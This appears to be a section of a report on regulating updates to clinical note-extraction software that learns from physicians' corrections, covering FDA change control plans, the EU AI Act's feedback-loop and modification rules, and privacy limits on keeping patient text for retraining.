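The maker of a device must generally apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If every round of retraining needed a new application, learning from corrections would be slow. Since December 2022, the law has allowed a company to describe future changes in a "predetermined change control plan" and have the agency review them along with the device. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a version from December 2024 and recommends the same three parts:

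- a description of the planned changes
- the methods for developing, testing and installing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

In the 2024 version, the FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the company can test, such as retraining on new data of the same kind. The company has to set the passing score beforehand. The test data must be separate from the training data and should generally come from different sites.

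Suppose a plan allows a company to retrain its extraction model every six months on checked corrections, and to install the new version if it reaches a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.85 on 500 newly labelled notes. If the next version has a precision of 0.93 but a recall of 0.82, the company can't install it under the plan. If the company installed it anyway, the FDA could treat the device as illegal to sell.

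A plan can include changes that the software makes automatically, as IDEAL-X does when the user opens the next report. The FDA regards these as more complex and suggests that companies limit how far the software can change. A plan can also allow different versions at different hospitals, but it has to state which local conditions justify them. Duke's ventilation-perfusion scans might be such a condition. In either case, users should learn when an update has changed the software's performance, because physicians may have got used to checking for the old version's mistakes.

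FDA guidance is not binding, although the laws it explains are. It is written for manufacturers, so it is unclear what applies when a hospital edits the prompt of a product it has bought.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a rule about feedback loops, but it uses the term more narrowly than this field does. Developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence those systems' later inputs, and they must take measures against any such loops. A false diagnosis creates such a loop if nobody corrects it and it later becomes a training label, so a physician who deletes the diagnosis helps to break the loop.

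Article 15 does not yet bind the makers of medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the EU AI Act in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to the law firm Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, these duties will apply to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Europe's medical device rules apply in the meantime.

The Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside body's assessment. It also lists some uses that are high-risk whether or not the software is a device, such as triage of emergency patients. Coding notes for a problem list is not one of them, so whether it is high-risk depends on the device rules. As in the United States, it is debatable whether software that only codes notes is a device. Team-NB, an association of the bodies that assess devices in Europe,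 says developers will go through a single procedure for both the Act and the device rules.

Even the 2028 date may not hold. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a separate reform that would exempt medical devices from the Act's high-risk requirements, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*. The Commission could still add specific requirements later. A company designing a feedback loop now therefore can't be sure that Article 15 will ever apply to it.

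### A filter, a prompt and new weights

Suppose a hospital's extraction software is regulated as a medical device in the United States and as a high-risk system in the EU, and its developer wants to make three changes in response to physicians' corrections.

| Change | United States | EU, from August 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| A filter hides symptoms from the list of suggestions | The developer documents it; new review only if it could significantly affect safety | Article 15's rule on loops probably doesn't apply, because the system has not learned anything |
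| The prompt tells the model to ignore relatives' diseases | Same test; a plan could cover this instruction, but probably not "improvements to the prompt" | Unclear whether revising a prompt counts as continued learning |
| The developer retrains the weights on corrections | Probably a new review, unless a plan covers it | The rule applies if the system continues to learn; unclear for occasional retraining |

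The American test depends on the effect of a change, so the simplest change is not always the safest. A filter that hides "nausea" may spare physicians some reading, but if it also hid "nausea after codeine", a drug reaction could disappear from the record. Carefully tested retraining might be less dangerous than such a filter.

The EU also lets developers of learning systems plan changes in advance. Under Article 43, changes that the developer specified before the first assessment do not count as a "substantial modification", so they do not require a new assessment. Under Article 25, anyone else who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the developer's legal duties. A hospital that rewrites a supplier's prompt might take on these duties without realising it. Whether one new sentence in a prompt is "substantial" would probably depend on how much it changed the output, which is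 hard to predict from the wording.

Neither set of rules governs MiADE in London, where the hospital relied on a safety case under English standards. In the United States, much of the software that adds diagnoses to problem lists may also fall outside device regulation. The hospital then has to decide for itself who approves a change. The accidental antidepressant alert is a good reason to have someone other than the person who wrote the change approve it, and to show the approver field-by-field results from rerunning old cases. A clinician should also approve any change that alters what counts as a fact, such as whether diabetes during a past pregnancy belongs on the problem list.

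### Keeping patients' text

Developers usually need the passage that the software misread to learn from a correction, but MiADE did not keep it. Kieseberg, Weippl and Holzinger listed unanswered legal questions about doctors who train software, including what information the doctor and the system may share, how much privacy protection that information needs, and who is responsible for the result. They knew of no guidelines at the time and noted that the law differs even between EU countries.

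The amended AI Act, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves EU data protection law in force. That law requires an organisation to have a specific purpose for keeping personal data, and to keep only as much as that purpose requires, for only as long as needed. Treating a patient and improving a product are different purposes, so a hospital that may keep a note for care can't assume it may also copy the note into a training set or send it to a supplier. Hospitals may forbid such copies altogether.

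A hospital has several ways to reduce the conflict, each with a cost:

- *Storing a pointer.* The original note usually stays in the patient's record anyway, so the hospital can store its reference number and the position of the sentence, and fetch the text when it retrains. This fails if the doctor has edited the note since, or if the input was a recording that the hospital has deleted.
- *Removing identifying details.* Developers can strip out names and dates and keep only the sentence. But "Diabetes, stroke." is useless without the words about the mother, and the more context they keep, the easier it may be to recognise the patient.
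- *Learning at once and deleting the text.* A program that learns by updating counts, like IDEAL-X, does not need the old reports. But nobody could then recheck a doubtful correction, rerun the case after a later change, or use it to train a replacement model.

Deleting the stored text may not remove all of it, because a fine-tuned LLM can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data.

The tamper-evident log makes the conflict worse, because it is designed to make deletions detectable. Kieseberg and colleagues did not address privacy, and their version for commercial databases preserves the whole history. A hospital could store the patient's text separately and put only its hash in the logged database. It could then delete the text without breaking the chain, but afterwards nobody could read what the doctor had seen.

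Physicians' comments can also contain sensitive information. Some clinicians at the two American organisations typed their passwords into the override box, apparently mistaking it for a login field, and staff had to add a program to screen the passwords out. Others wrote clinical messages there, such as "implant is MRI compatible", which never reached the people doing the scan. The hospital therefore has to tell physicians on the correction form who will read it, and protect what they write as carefully as the notes.
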